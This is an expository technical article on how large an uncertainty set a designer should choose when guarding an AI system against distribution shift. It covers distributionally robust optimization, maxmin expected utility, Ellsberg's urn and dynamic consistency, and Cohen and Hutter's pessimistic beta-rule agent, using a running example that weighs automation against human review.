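# Choosing how much deployment uncertainty an AI system should guard against

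## What an uncertainty set is and why its size decides the outcome

An uncertainty set is the collection of deployment conditions that a performance guarantee covers. Statisticians and operations researchers developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century for decisions in which they did not trust their own probabilities, and machine learning researchers now use it to train and assess AI systems. Developers build a system from data gathered in one setting and run it in another, without knowing in advance exactly how the two will differ. Under a robust guarantee, the system's average loss (a measure of how badly it performs) stays below a stated figure in every setting the set includes. The designer has to decide how many settings to include, and which.

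A setting here means a probability distribution, which describes how often each kind of case occurs and which answers are right for it. The nominal distribution is the designer's best single estimate of deployment conditions, usually the training data or a model fitted to them. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in deployment. New users, a new region or the passage of time can cause it.

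Distribution shift can have a large effect on language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) covers 192 real cases in which a deployed model's prompts changed over time or came from different user groups or regions. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%. Test scores also become less useful as they age. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that, across 19 open models and 12 dated benchmarks, recent evaluations predicted near-future performance better than older ones did.

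### Why more data does not remove the problem

Two different errors separate what a designer measures in training from what happens in deployment. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, write the split for a simple average. If D is the quantity of interest and the designer has n observations of it, then

$$\bar D_n - E_{\text{deploy}}[D] \;=\; \big(\bar D_n - E_{\text{train}}[D]\big) \;+\; \big(E_{\text{train}}[D] - E_{\text{deploy}}[D]\big)$$

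The first bracket is sampling error, which depends on the sample size n and arises because the sample differs by chance from the population it was drawn from. The second is shift, the difference between that population and the one in deployment, which does not depend on n.

Suppose that 5% of cases in the training population are of some unfamiliar kind. A sample of 1,000 cases estimates that share with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 cuts the standard error to 0.07. If the share in deployment is 20%, both estimates are off by about 15 points, and the larger sample only makes the designer more confident in the wrong number. Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values don't reflect this error because they measure only sampling error, as Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) point out in *The s-value*.

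Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully by post, was off by roughly 4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The researchers calculated that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. The error came from a skewed sample rather than a change in the world after deployment, but the arithmetic is the same because in both cases the data come from a different population than the one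 the claim is about.

The pattern also appears in machine learning. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors on topics and text generators absent from their training data. Accuracy fell, and pooling several training sets did not fully restore it.

A formal bound makes the same separation. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training: it minimizes average loss on the data and makes no allowance for shift. Their bound on its excess loss in deployment has the form

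$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; L\cdot d(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{deploy}}) \;+\; (J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{deploy}}) \;+\; \frac{C}{\sqrt n}$$

Excess loss is the amount by which a decision's loss in deployment exceeds the lowest loss any decision could achieve there. L is the fastest rate at which loss can change as a case changes, d is a distance between the two distributions, and each J is the lowest achievable loss in its setting. More data shrinks the last term towards zero but does not change the other two. The paper also gives an example in which the first term cannot be improved.

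Corrupted records introduce another error before sampling. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that designers should handle this error separately rather than widen the uncertainty set to absorb it. Corrupted records put the centre of the set in the wrong place, and widening the set to compensate can produce guarantees that weaken as the number of dimensions in the data grows.

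### The worst-case rule

Designers commonly build an uncertainty set by drawing a ball around the nominal distribution. If the nominal distribution is P̂ and d measures distance between distributions, the set is

$$\mathcal U_r=\{P : d(P,\hat P)\le r\}$$

The number r is the radius, the largest distance from the nominal distribution that the set allows. For any decision x, the worst-case expected loss is the highest average loss that x incurs under any distribution in the set. The worst-case rule then chooses the decision for which that figure is lowest:

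$$\min_{x}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal U_r}\;E_P[\text{loss}(x,Z)]$$

where Z is a case that the system has to handle. The inner maximum comes first in the calculation. The designer takes one decision, searches the set for the distribution that hurts it most, writes down the loss, and repeats this for every other decision. Different decisions may have different worst distributions. Textbooks often describe the search as a game against a hostile Nature, but the designer need not believe that the world is hostile. A loss limit that holds under the worst member of the set holds under all the others.

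In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) place this rule between two older ones. With a radius of zero, the set contains only the nominal distribution, and the rule becomes ordinary minimization of expected loss. At the other extreme, the set contains every distribution over the possible cases. The worst of these puts all its probability on the most damaging case, so the designer guards against that case regardless of how likely it is.

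### Two ways to measure distance

A radius has no meaning until the designer says what it measures. Two distances dominate the literature. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities case by case:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)=\sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

The KL divergence of P from the nominal distribution is the logarithm of the ratio between a case's probability under P and its probability under the nominal distribution, averaged over cases drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and infinite when P gives any probability to a case that the nominal distribution rules out. A KL ball around the raw training data therefore contains only reweightings of cases already in the data, however large the radius.

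The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand: the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. In symbols,

$$W_1(P,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\;E_\gamma\big[d(Z,\hat Z)\big]$$

where γ ranges over all plans for moving the sand from P̂ to P, and d(Z, Ẑ) is the distance between an original case and the case it turns into. A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius can contain cases that never appeared in training. The radius limits the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels, so much of the probability can move to nearby cases, or a very small part of it to distant ones. In return, the designer has to say how far apart any two cases are, which is easy for sales figures and much harder for sentences.

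Neither number measures danger directly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that, for catastrophic failures, a larger distance can't be taken to mean a larger risk without knowing which features changed. A small change among rare, high-stakes cases can matter a great deal even if average performance doesn't change.

### A running example

Consider a system that handles a stream of cases, most of them familiar and a fraction q of them unfamiliar. In the training data q was 0.05. The designer can choose among three arrangements:

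- Full automation loses nothing on a familiar case and 10 on an unfamiliar one, an average of 10q.
- Partial human review loses 0.8 on a familiar case, mostly in staff time, and 4.8 on an unfamiliar one, an average of 0.8 + 4q.
- Full review loses 2 on every case.

At the nominal value of q, automation is best because it loses 0.5 per case, compared with 1.0 for partial review and 2 for full review.

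Suppose the designer wants a guarantee for every q up to some limit Q. None of the three losses falls as q rises, so the worst case for each option is q = Q.

| Largest q in the set (Q) | Full automation | Partial review | Full review | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Full automation |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Full automation |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Partial review |
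| 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Full review |

The choice changes at the values of Q where two options have equal worst-case losses. Automation and partial review tie when 10Q = 0.8 + 4Q, at Q = 0.133. Partial and full review tie when 0.8 + 4Q = 2, at Q = 0.3. The rule selects automation below 0.133, partial review between 0.133 and 0.3, and full review above 0.3. The data, the options and their losses are the same in every row of the table, so the size of the set alone determines whether people check none, some or all of the cases.

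The same thresholds can be stated as radii. In KL divergence (with natural logarithms), the decision changes at 0.051 and 0.324. In Wasserstein distance, it changes at 0.083 and 0.25 if the designer places familiar and unfamiliar cases one unit apart, and at about 0.42 and 1.25 if the designer places them five units apart. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 therefore leads to partial review on the first scale and full automation on the second, for the same system.

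This set allows only for changes in how often unfamiliar cases arrive. If those cases became harder, so that automation lost 20 on each instead of 10, a guarantee over q would not cover the change at any value of Q.

### Sets that are too small and sets that are too large

When the set is too small, deployment falls outside it and the guarantee does not apply. A designer who sets Q at 0.10 chooses automation and can promise an average loss of at most 1.0. If q is actually 0.25, the average loss is 2.5, whereas partial review would have lost only 1.8. A set can also miss the true q and still lead to the right decision. With Q at 0.20, the designer picks partial review, which is still the best option at q = 0.25, although its loss of 1.8 exceeds the promised maximum of 1.6. Someone who relies on the promise therefore needs the set to contain the true q, while someone who only wants a good decision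 needs it to lead to the best option.

Defining an uncertainty set does not keep deployment conditions inside it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about open-ended conversation with language models. An evaluator can define a distribution over every possible input, but future conversations may not follow it. Someone still has to argue that the evaluation data resemble the intended use.

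When the set is too large, by contrast, the guarantee holds but the designer loses more than necessary. If Q is 0.40, the designer chooses full review and loses 2 per case. If q stays at 0.05, 1.5 of that loss was avoidable. This extra loss under nominal conditions is the price of robustness.

Li, Mao and colleagues derive a bound for the worst-case rule that shows both faults. A positive radius replaces the distance between the training and deployment distributions with the distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of the set, which is zero once the set contains the deployment distribution. It also adds a penalty that never falls as the radius grows. After that point, a larger radius adds no protection and can still increase the penalty.

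Their simulation of a stock-ordering problem tests this. Ten shops order goods before they know demand, and average demand is higher in deployment than in training. When the designer underestimated the rise, the worst-case rule generally did better than ordinary training, which assumes no shift. When the designer overestimated it and advance orders were cheap (5 per unit, compared with 30 for an emergency order), the rule bought so much stock that total cost was substantially higher than under ordinary training. This disadvantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive. The direction of the shift was known in this simulation, but the result still shows that a larger radius is not always the cautious choice.

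Very large sets can also make a guarantee useless. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies classifiers that return a list of candidate labels and guarantee that the right label is on the list at a chosen rate. On inputs degraded by effects such as fog and motion blur, a large enough radius achieved the promised rate, but enlarging one component of the radius pushed the lists towards including every possible label. A list of every label is always correct but gives the user no information. Kuhn and colleagues cite a related result in finance. As the Wasserstein radius grows without limit, the best worst-case portfolio splits the money equally among all available assets, regardless of the investor's data.

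The training data cannot determine how large the set should be to balance these faults. Jeong and Rothenhäusler note that the size of a shift is generally unknown, and Li, Mao and colleagues add that reliable learning is generally impossible when the shift is arbitrary and the designer knows nothing about it beyond the training sample. The designer must therefore supply the missing information, which can take three forms. Under maxmin expected utility, a rule that economists derived from axioms about rational preference, the designer states a set of probabilities. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the designer states a radius around a nominal distribution. In info-gap theory and the related method of robust satisficing, the designer states a target loss, which is the highest acceptable expected loss, and then looks for the option that can meet it most robustly. Some of these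 are easier to state than others. A manager with no idea whether q could reach 0.133 may know quite well that an average loss above 1.6 would make the project fail.

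## Maxmin expected utility: what a set of probabilities represents

Maxmin expected utility ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. If utility is negative loss, this is the worst-case rule described above, except that the set need not be a ball around a nominal distribution. Economists arrived at the rule through a puzzle about betting, in which sensible people make choices that no single probability distribution can explain.

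### Ellsberg's urn

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) opens with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if it names that ball's colour. People choose between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". In experiments they typically choose red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second.

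Let b be the probability of black. Red has probability 1/3, which leaves 2/3 − b for yellow. Preferring red to black implies that b is below 1/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1 − b and "black or yellow" with probability 2/3, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that b is above 1/3. No value of b satisfies both conditions.

A set of probabilities does fit. Suppose the agent allows every b from 0 to 2/3 and counts missing the prize as a loss of 100.

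| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 66.7 |
| Black | b | 0 | 100 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 66.7 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 33.3 |

Someone who follows the worst-case rule bets on red and then on "black or yellow", as most people do. Both bets have known odds. Economists call a lack of known odds "ambiguity" and a preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

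### The axioms and the theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) identifies which preferences are equivalent to following this rule. In its framework, an option assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, such as each colour of ball. Two options can therefore be mixed, for instance by flipping a coin to decide which one counts.

Four of their six axioms are routine. The agent can rank any two options, and the ranking is transitive. Small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference. An option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The agent strictly prefers at least one option to another.

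Certainty independence, the new axiom, requires that an agent's ranking of two options not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option whose result is the same in every state. Classical expected utility theory requires this for any third option, and Ellsberg's choices violate that stronger requirement. Suppose the bets on red and on black are each mixed half-and-half with a bet on yellow. The first mixture gives an even chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, and the second gives an even chance if it is black or yellow. Under the classical axiom, anyone who prefers red to black must then prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but most people have the opposite preference. A third option with a constant result cannot cause this reversal because it doesn't offset the uncertainty in either bet.

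Uncertainty aversion, the other distinctive axiom, requires an agent who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one alone. A bet on black alone or yellow alone might have no chance of winning. Flipping a coin to choose between the two bets hedges against this, and wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, because black and yellow balls together make up two thirds of the total.

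Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a loss scale and a set C of probability distributions such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \max_{P\in C}E_P[\text{loss}(f)] \;\le\; \max_{P\in C}E_P[\text{loss}(g)]$$

where f ≿ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g. The set is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. The proof starts by building the loss scale from choices among lotteries with known odds. It then assigns each option the sure loss that the agent finds equally bad. Certainty independence implies that adding a constant to an option's losses adds the same constant to this figure, and that multiplying the losses multiplies it. Uncertainty aversion implies that the figure for a mixture is never worse than the average of the figures for its parts. Any function with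 these properties is the maximum of a family of ordinary averages, and each average corresponds to one distribution in C.

Only one set C fits a given agent's preferences, so in principle an observer could recover it from the agent's choices. If the agent values a bet on black as much as a lottery with a 20% chance of the same prize, 0.2 is the lowest probability of black in its set. The agent's valuation of a bet against black gives the highest probability of black.

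The theorem takes the designer's preferences as given and derives a unique set from them, but it doesn't limit the set's size or settle how large it should be. In the running example, a designer who guards against every share q of unfamiliar cases up to 0.10 and one who guards against every q up to 0.40 make opposite choices, yet both satisfy all six axioms. So does a designer who is sure that q is 0.05 and whose set has a single member.

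### Separating information from caution

Economists often interpret C as the agent's beliefs. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) object that the 1989 model contains no description of what the agent knows, so nothing in it supports that interpretation. The description of Ellsberg's urn implies only that b lies between 0 and 2/3. If someone acts as though b lay between 0.2 and 0.47, an observer can't tell whether they know more about the urn or are less cautious than they could be.

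Gajdos and colleagues therefore put the information into the model. Their agent ranks pairs, each made up of an option and a set P of distributions that the available information allows. Axioms parallel to those of 1989 then yield a map φ from the information set to the set that the agent actually uses:

$$\text{value of }(P,f)=\max_{p\in\varphi(P)}E_p[\text{loss}(f)]$$

Two further axioms keep φ(P) inside P. Under the first, an agent given one exact distribution must judge an option only by the odds of its outcomes. Under the second, if one option is at least as good as another under every distribution in P, the agent must rank it at least as high overall. With one more technical condition, a more cautious agent always selects a set that contains the less cautious agent's set, even if the two differ in their attitude to ordinary risk.

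A more specific version shrinks the information set towards its centre:

$$\varphi(P)=(1-\varepsilon)\{s(P)\}+\varepsilon P$$

Here s(P) is the Steiner point, a kind of geometric centre that is the midpoint when P is an interval. The number ε measures aversion to imprecision and runs from 0 to 1. When ε is 0, the agent minimizes expected loss using the centre alone, and when ε is 1, it guards against every probability distribution consistent with the information. In Ellsberg's urn, an ε of 0.4 gives a range of probabilities from 0.2 to 0.47.

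Suppose the evidence in the running example shows only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.40. The midpoint is 0.225, so the designer guards against every q up to 0.225 + 0.175ε. When ε is 0, the designer chooses partial review, which loses 1.7 per case at the midpoint, compared with 2.25 for automation and 2 for full review. When ε exceeds about 0.43, the limit exceeds 0.3 and the designer chooses full review. Two designers who disagree about full review can therefore find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

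They still have to agree on the information set and on ε. Gajdos and colleagues take the set as given and do not explain how to construct one, and ε is a matter of preference. In their model, the choice also depends heavily on the boundary of the set. Here, automation is the best option at the training value of 0.05, but it is not chosen at any ε because the set's midpoint is so much higher.

Alpha-maxmin is an older way to separate the two, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. It weights the worst and best cases:

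$$\alpha\max_{P\in C}E_P[\text{loss}(f)]+(1-\alpha)\min_{P\in C}E_P[\text{loss}(f)]$$

Economists usually interpret C as the ambiguity the agent perceives and α as its attitude to that ambiguity. Setting α to 1 gives the pure worst-case rule. Lower values can describe people who avoid ambiguity in some situations and seek it in others, as experiments have found. If q lies between 0.05 and 0.40, automation scores 0.5 + 3.5α, partial review scores 1 + 1.4α, and full review always scores 2. The choice moves from automation to partial review at α = 0.24 and to full review at α = 0.71.

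Choices alone don't reveal which α and which set of probabilities produced them. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, give an example with three states. One agent has an α of 1 and thinks the probability of the first state lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Another has an α of 3/4 and a range from 1/6 to 5/6. In both cases the other two states share the remaining probability equally. The two agents make the same choices. For instance, a bet on the first state is worth a 1/3 chance of the prize to each of them, since ¾ × 1/6 + ¼ × 5/6 = 1/3. An observer could describe their behaviour as great caution about a little ambiguity or as less caution about more ambiguity.

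The two agents differ once they learn that the third state has not occurred. If each updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the agent with an α of 1 values the bet on the first state like a 0.50 chance of winning, and the other values it like a 0.44 chance. So the split between ambiguity and attitude affects what each agent does later, even though it made no difference at first.

Frick and colleagues solve this by also asking which comparisons the agent regards as beyond dispute, because one option is at least as good under every distribution in the set. Together with the agent's ordinary choices, these judgements determine both α and C. In the running example, a designer whose set stops at a q of 0.20 would regard partial review as indisputably better than full review. A designer whose set reaches 0.40 might also choose partial review, with an α of 0.5, but would not regard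 it as indisputably better, because full review is better whenever q exceeds 0.3.

### Plans that change after learning

Most objections to maxmin expected utility concern what happens when an agent learns something and chooses again. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that these problems are serious enough to count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational at all. Their case, with one step that their critics also accept, runs as follows:

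1. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. If two options give the same result in some states, their ranking should not depend on what that result is. The two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs pay the same if the ball is yellow, yet changing that common payment from $0 to $100 reverses people's choice.
2. An agent who violates the principle must, in some situations, either abandon a plan that it judged best at the start or let outcomes that are no longer possible influence its choice.
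3. Such an agent may refuse free information or take account of money that it has already spent and cannot recover.
4. Most economists would call that behaviour absurd or irrational, so the preferences behind it are not rational either.

The urn shows how an agent comes to refuse information. Offered "red or yellow" or "black or yellow" with no further news, the worst-case rule picks "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3. Now suppose that someone will first tell the agent whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the agent updates every distribution in its set:

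$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+b},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{b}{1/3+b}$$

As b increases from 0 to 2/3, the first probability falls from 1 to 1/3 and the second rises from 0 to 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent bets on red, although it wanted to bet on black before the news. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. An agent that foresees it would rather not hear the news, because the news would leave it with "red or yellow", which guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning. If its losses are proportional to money, it would pay up to $33 to avoid being told.

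Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the sets of probabilities in these theories have little in common with beliefs as economists normally understand them, because there is no useful way to update the sets. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a misapplied habit. In everyday life the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, so people learn to avoid bets with unknown odds, and they carry the habit into experiments where nobody is cheating.

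Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the arithmetic but disputes that the behaviour is irrational. A theory can have any two of three properties, but not all three: representing every attitude to ambiguity, making agents carry out their original plans, and making their choices depend only on what is still possible. In Siniscalchi's view, the agent in the urn example is giving up information in exchange for commitment, because hearing the news would leave the decision to a later self with different preferences. If the agent could bind itself to a plan in advance, information would never hurt, because the agent could commit to ignoring it.

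A variation on the example quantifies this exchange. Suppose that without news the agent can bet only on "red or yellow" or on black alone, so it can guarantee at most a 1/3 chance of winning. With news, it could plan to bet on black if the ball is not yellow and to collect if it is, which guarantees a 2/3 chance. An agent that cannot commit will switch to red once it learns the ball is not yellow, which lowers the guarantee to 1/3 again and exactly cancels the value of the information.

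Siniscalchi concedes that an agent who fails to foresee its own reversals is not rational, because it can end up with an option that is worse in every state. The reply also does not remove the loss in performance, since a system that guarantees 1/3 when it could have guaranteed 2/3 does worse even if its preferences are coherent. Siniscalchi's argument depends on the agent having reconsidered its preferences and kept them, but a designer choosing a rule for a system has no reason to treat the system's preferences as settled in that way.

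Another response is to let past possibilities affect the agent's current choices. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating rules that discard some of the distributions in the set so that the original plan remains the best. The agent then carries out its plans, but its choices can depend on sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this dependence, and Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings because two agents with the same information may end up perceiving different amounts of ambiguity.

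Sujoy Mukerji, an economist who helped develop the newer smooth ambiguity model, answered Al-Najjar and Weinstein on broader grounds. Mukerji argued that their objections do not apply to newer models, that Ellsberg's examples are too narrow a basis for judging whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable, and that ambiguity-averse preferences help to explain economic behaviour. In making the first point, Mukerji implicitly concedes that the objections have some force against older models such as maxmin. The point is also weaker than it looks, because the smooth ambiguity model has a similar problem. In that model, the agent assigns probabilities to the candidate distributions themselves and gives extra weight to those under which it does badly. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, show that this model too needs a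 special restriction for agents to both carry out their plans and ignore what is no longer possible. Mukerji's point about explaining behaviour may be right, but it doesn't help someone decide how a system ought to choose.

### Recursive multiple priors

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, remove the inconsistency by restricting which sets an agent may use. They fix in advance what the agent will learn and in what order. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that can be assembled from the parts of its members. When the agent will first learn which of the events F₁, F₂ and so on has occurred, the set must contain every

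$$P=\sum_i m(F_i)\,p_i(\,\cdot\mid F_i)$$

where m and each pᵢ may be different members of the set. In other words, the agent can take its probabilities for the news from one distribution and its probabilities after each piece of news from others. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that follows maxmin expected utility at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each member by Bayes' rule.

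Any set can be enlarged until it is rectangular, but the larger set can include probabilities that the agent knows are wrong. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose again that the agent will first learn whether the ball is yellow. The original set allows a probability of yellow between 0 and 2/3 and, if the ball is not yellow, a probability of red between 1/3 and 1. Combining these freely lets the overall probability of red range from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. "Black or yellow" now has a worst-case probability of 0, so the agent prefers "red or yellow" both before and after learning that the ball is not yellow. Its preferences are consistent, but it no longer prefers "black or yellow", which is the choice the theory was meant to explain.

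If the agent will first learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, so nothing has to be added. The right size of the set therefore depends on both what the designer knows now and the order in which information will arrive. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting. They defend it by arguing that a theory without it needs extra assumptions about how an agent settles conflicts between its present and future preferences.

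The restriction is tighter when several agents learn different things. In *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, Ellis studies games in which each player knows some private fact about itself. If every player carries out its plans and ignores what is no longer possible, they all behave as if they had ordinary probabilities for one another's private facts, so they show no ambiguity aversion about those facts.

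Other theorists try to give up less. Bade's *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (2022) permits only one kind of inconsistency, in which agents do not revise their preferences after seeing the result of an independent random draw. Under this approach, different attitudes to ambiguity still lead to different behaviour, and information is almost always valuable. Hill's *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (2020) argues that the conflict disappears if theorists apply dynamic consistency only to the contingencies the decision maker has in mind.

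### When learning widens the set

Under prior-by-prior updating, new evidence can increase an agent's uncertainty whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation. An example uses the two urns from a second Ellsberg puzzle, which Machina and Siniscalchi also describe. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball from each and tells the agent only whether the two colours match.

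Let p be the share of black balls in the unknown urn. Before the news, the ball from the known urn is black with probability exactly 1/2. The colours match with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is also 1/2 for every p. If they match, then

$$P(\text{known ball is black}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12\,p}{\tfrac12}=p$$

and if they do not match, the probability is 1 − p. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent starts with an exact probability of 1/2 and ends with the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever news it hears.

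The agent can now take a bet that pays $100 if the known ball is black and costs $40 if it is red. Before the news, the bet has an expected gain of $30, so the agent accepts. After either piece of news, the worst case is a certain loss of $40, so the agent refuses. The objection assumes that an agent should refuse a bet now if it will refuse it whatever the news turns out to be. An agent that follows the worst-case rule at each step violates this principle.

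A defender can reply that the wide range is accurate. Once the agent knows that the colours match, the known ball's likely colour depends on the contents of the unknown urn, so claiming a probability of 1/2 would mean claiming to know those contents. This reply justifies the range, but it doesn't settle how the agent should act on it. An agent that ignored the news would gain $30 on average whatever the unknown urn contained.

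Rectangularity removes the reversal, but it makes the agent refuse the bet from the start, even though the agent can see that half the balls in the urn are black. The original set links the two possible updates, which are always p and 1 − p. A rectangular set lets them vary separately, so the known ball's initial probability of being black also ranges from 0 to 1.

### Whether a single prior would do as well

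Statisticians have a more general reason to doubt that designers need sets of probabilities. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule has an expected loss at least as low under all possible conditions and lower under some. A prior is one probability distribution over those conditions. Abraham Wald's complete-class theorems, proved around 1950, show that, under certain technical assumptions, every admissible rule minimizes expected loss for some prior or is a limit of rules that do. If designers should use only admissible rules, and each corresponds to a prior, it seems that they could state the prior and leave out the set.

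In the running example, a designer who guards against every q up to 0.20 chooses partial review, and so does one who expects q to be 0.20. Any estimate between 0.133 and 0.3 would lead to the same choice. For a single decision, then, the set is only a way of choosing among options that some prior would also support.

However, the theorem gives a prior for each rule, and that prior may not fit the agent's other decisions. Betting on red is best if b is 0.2, and betting on "black or yellow" is best if b is 0.5, but no b makes both choices strictly best. A critic could treat the two choices as one plan, with a coin flip to decide which bet counts. Choosing red and "black or yellow" then wins half the time whatever the urn contains, and this plan is optimal if b is 1/3. But all four possible plans win half the time when b is 1/3, so that prior gives no reason to prefer the plan people choose.

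The argument has more force against agents that reapply the worst-case rule after each observation. In the example with two urns, such an agent refuses the bet after either piece of news and gains nothing, whereas always accepting would gain $30 on average for every value of p. Always refusing is therefore inadmissible, and it is not optimal under any prior over p. If the agent instead applied the rule once, to complete plans made before the news, it would choose to accept. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the whole policy before deployment, provided the system follows it even where a new worst-case calculation would give a different answer. This is harder to arrange for learning agents built on the worst-case rule, because they plan again as their information changes.

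## Pessimistic agents that set their own uncertainty

Maxmin expected utility takes its set of probabilities as given. A learning system could instead derive the set from its observations and revise it after each one. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent that does this. Its designer picks a single number, β, which controls how much of the agent's own probability must be included when finding the worst case.

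### The beta rule

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinitely long. Each world-model gives the probability of every possible observation and loss, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. It also has a prior weight, the probability that the agent initially assigns to its being the true one. Losses run from 0 to 1. At every time step the agent does the following:

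1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps them, from the top down, until their total weight exceeds β.
3. It picks the policy (a full plan of action) with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the models it has kept.
4. It decides whether to let a mentor choose the next action instead. The mentor can be a person or a policy that the designers already know to be safe.

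If ν₁, ν₂ and so on are the world-models in order of their current weight w, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\nu\in\{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_k\}}E_\nu^\pi[\text{loss}],\qquad k=\text{the smallest number with}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}w(\nu_i)>\beta$$

In step 4, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, then calculates the loss that the mentor would incur. The mentor acts if this loss is lower than the agent's own worst-case loss by more than a random margin, or if every policy has the maximum possible worst-case loss.

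In the running example, suppose the agent gives weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 to models in which the share q of unfamiliar cases is 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5.

| β | Values of q kept | Full automation | Partial review | Full review | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Full automation |
| 0.85 | 0.05, 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Partial review |
| 0.95 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Partial review |
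| 0.98 | All four | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Full review |

An agent that minimized ordinary expected loss would use the mean of q, which is 0.0975. It would choose automation because its expected loss is 0.975, compared with 1.19 for partial review. This agent gives the most pessimistic model a weight of 3%. Under the beta rule, the same model has no influence when β is 0.96 but determines the outcome when β is 0.97.

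The rule also depends on how finely the designer divides the models. If the designer replaced the first model with 35 near-copies, each with a weight of 0.02, the model with q at 0.5 would rank above all of them, and even a β of 0.6 would lead to full review.

The designer chooses β once, and the set then shrinks as evidence arrives. If one of the first 20 cases is unfamiliar, the weights become about 0.90, 0.09, 0.005 and almost zero, and an agent with a β of 0.98 moves from full to partial review. If 5 of the first 100 are unfamiliar, the first model has more than 99% of the weight, and the agent moves to full automation.

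### What the guarantee covers

An agent that becomes this confident could still do badly if conditions changed later. Cohen and Hutter's main theorem addresses this danger and concerns events that have never happened before, including catastrophes the designers cannot describe.

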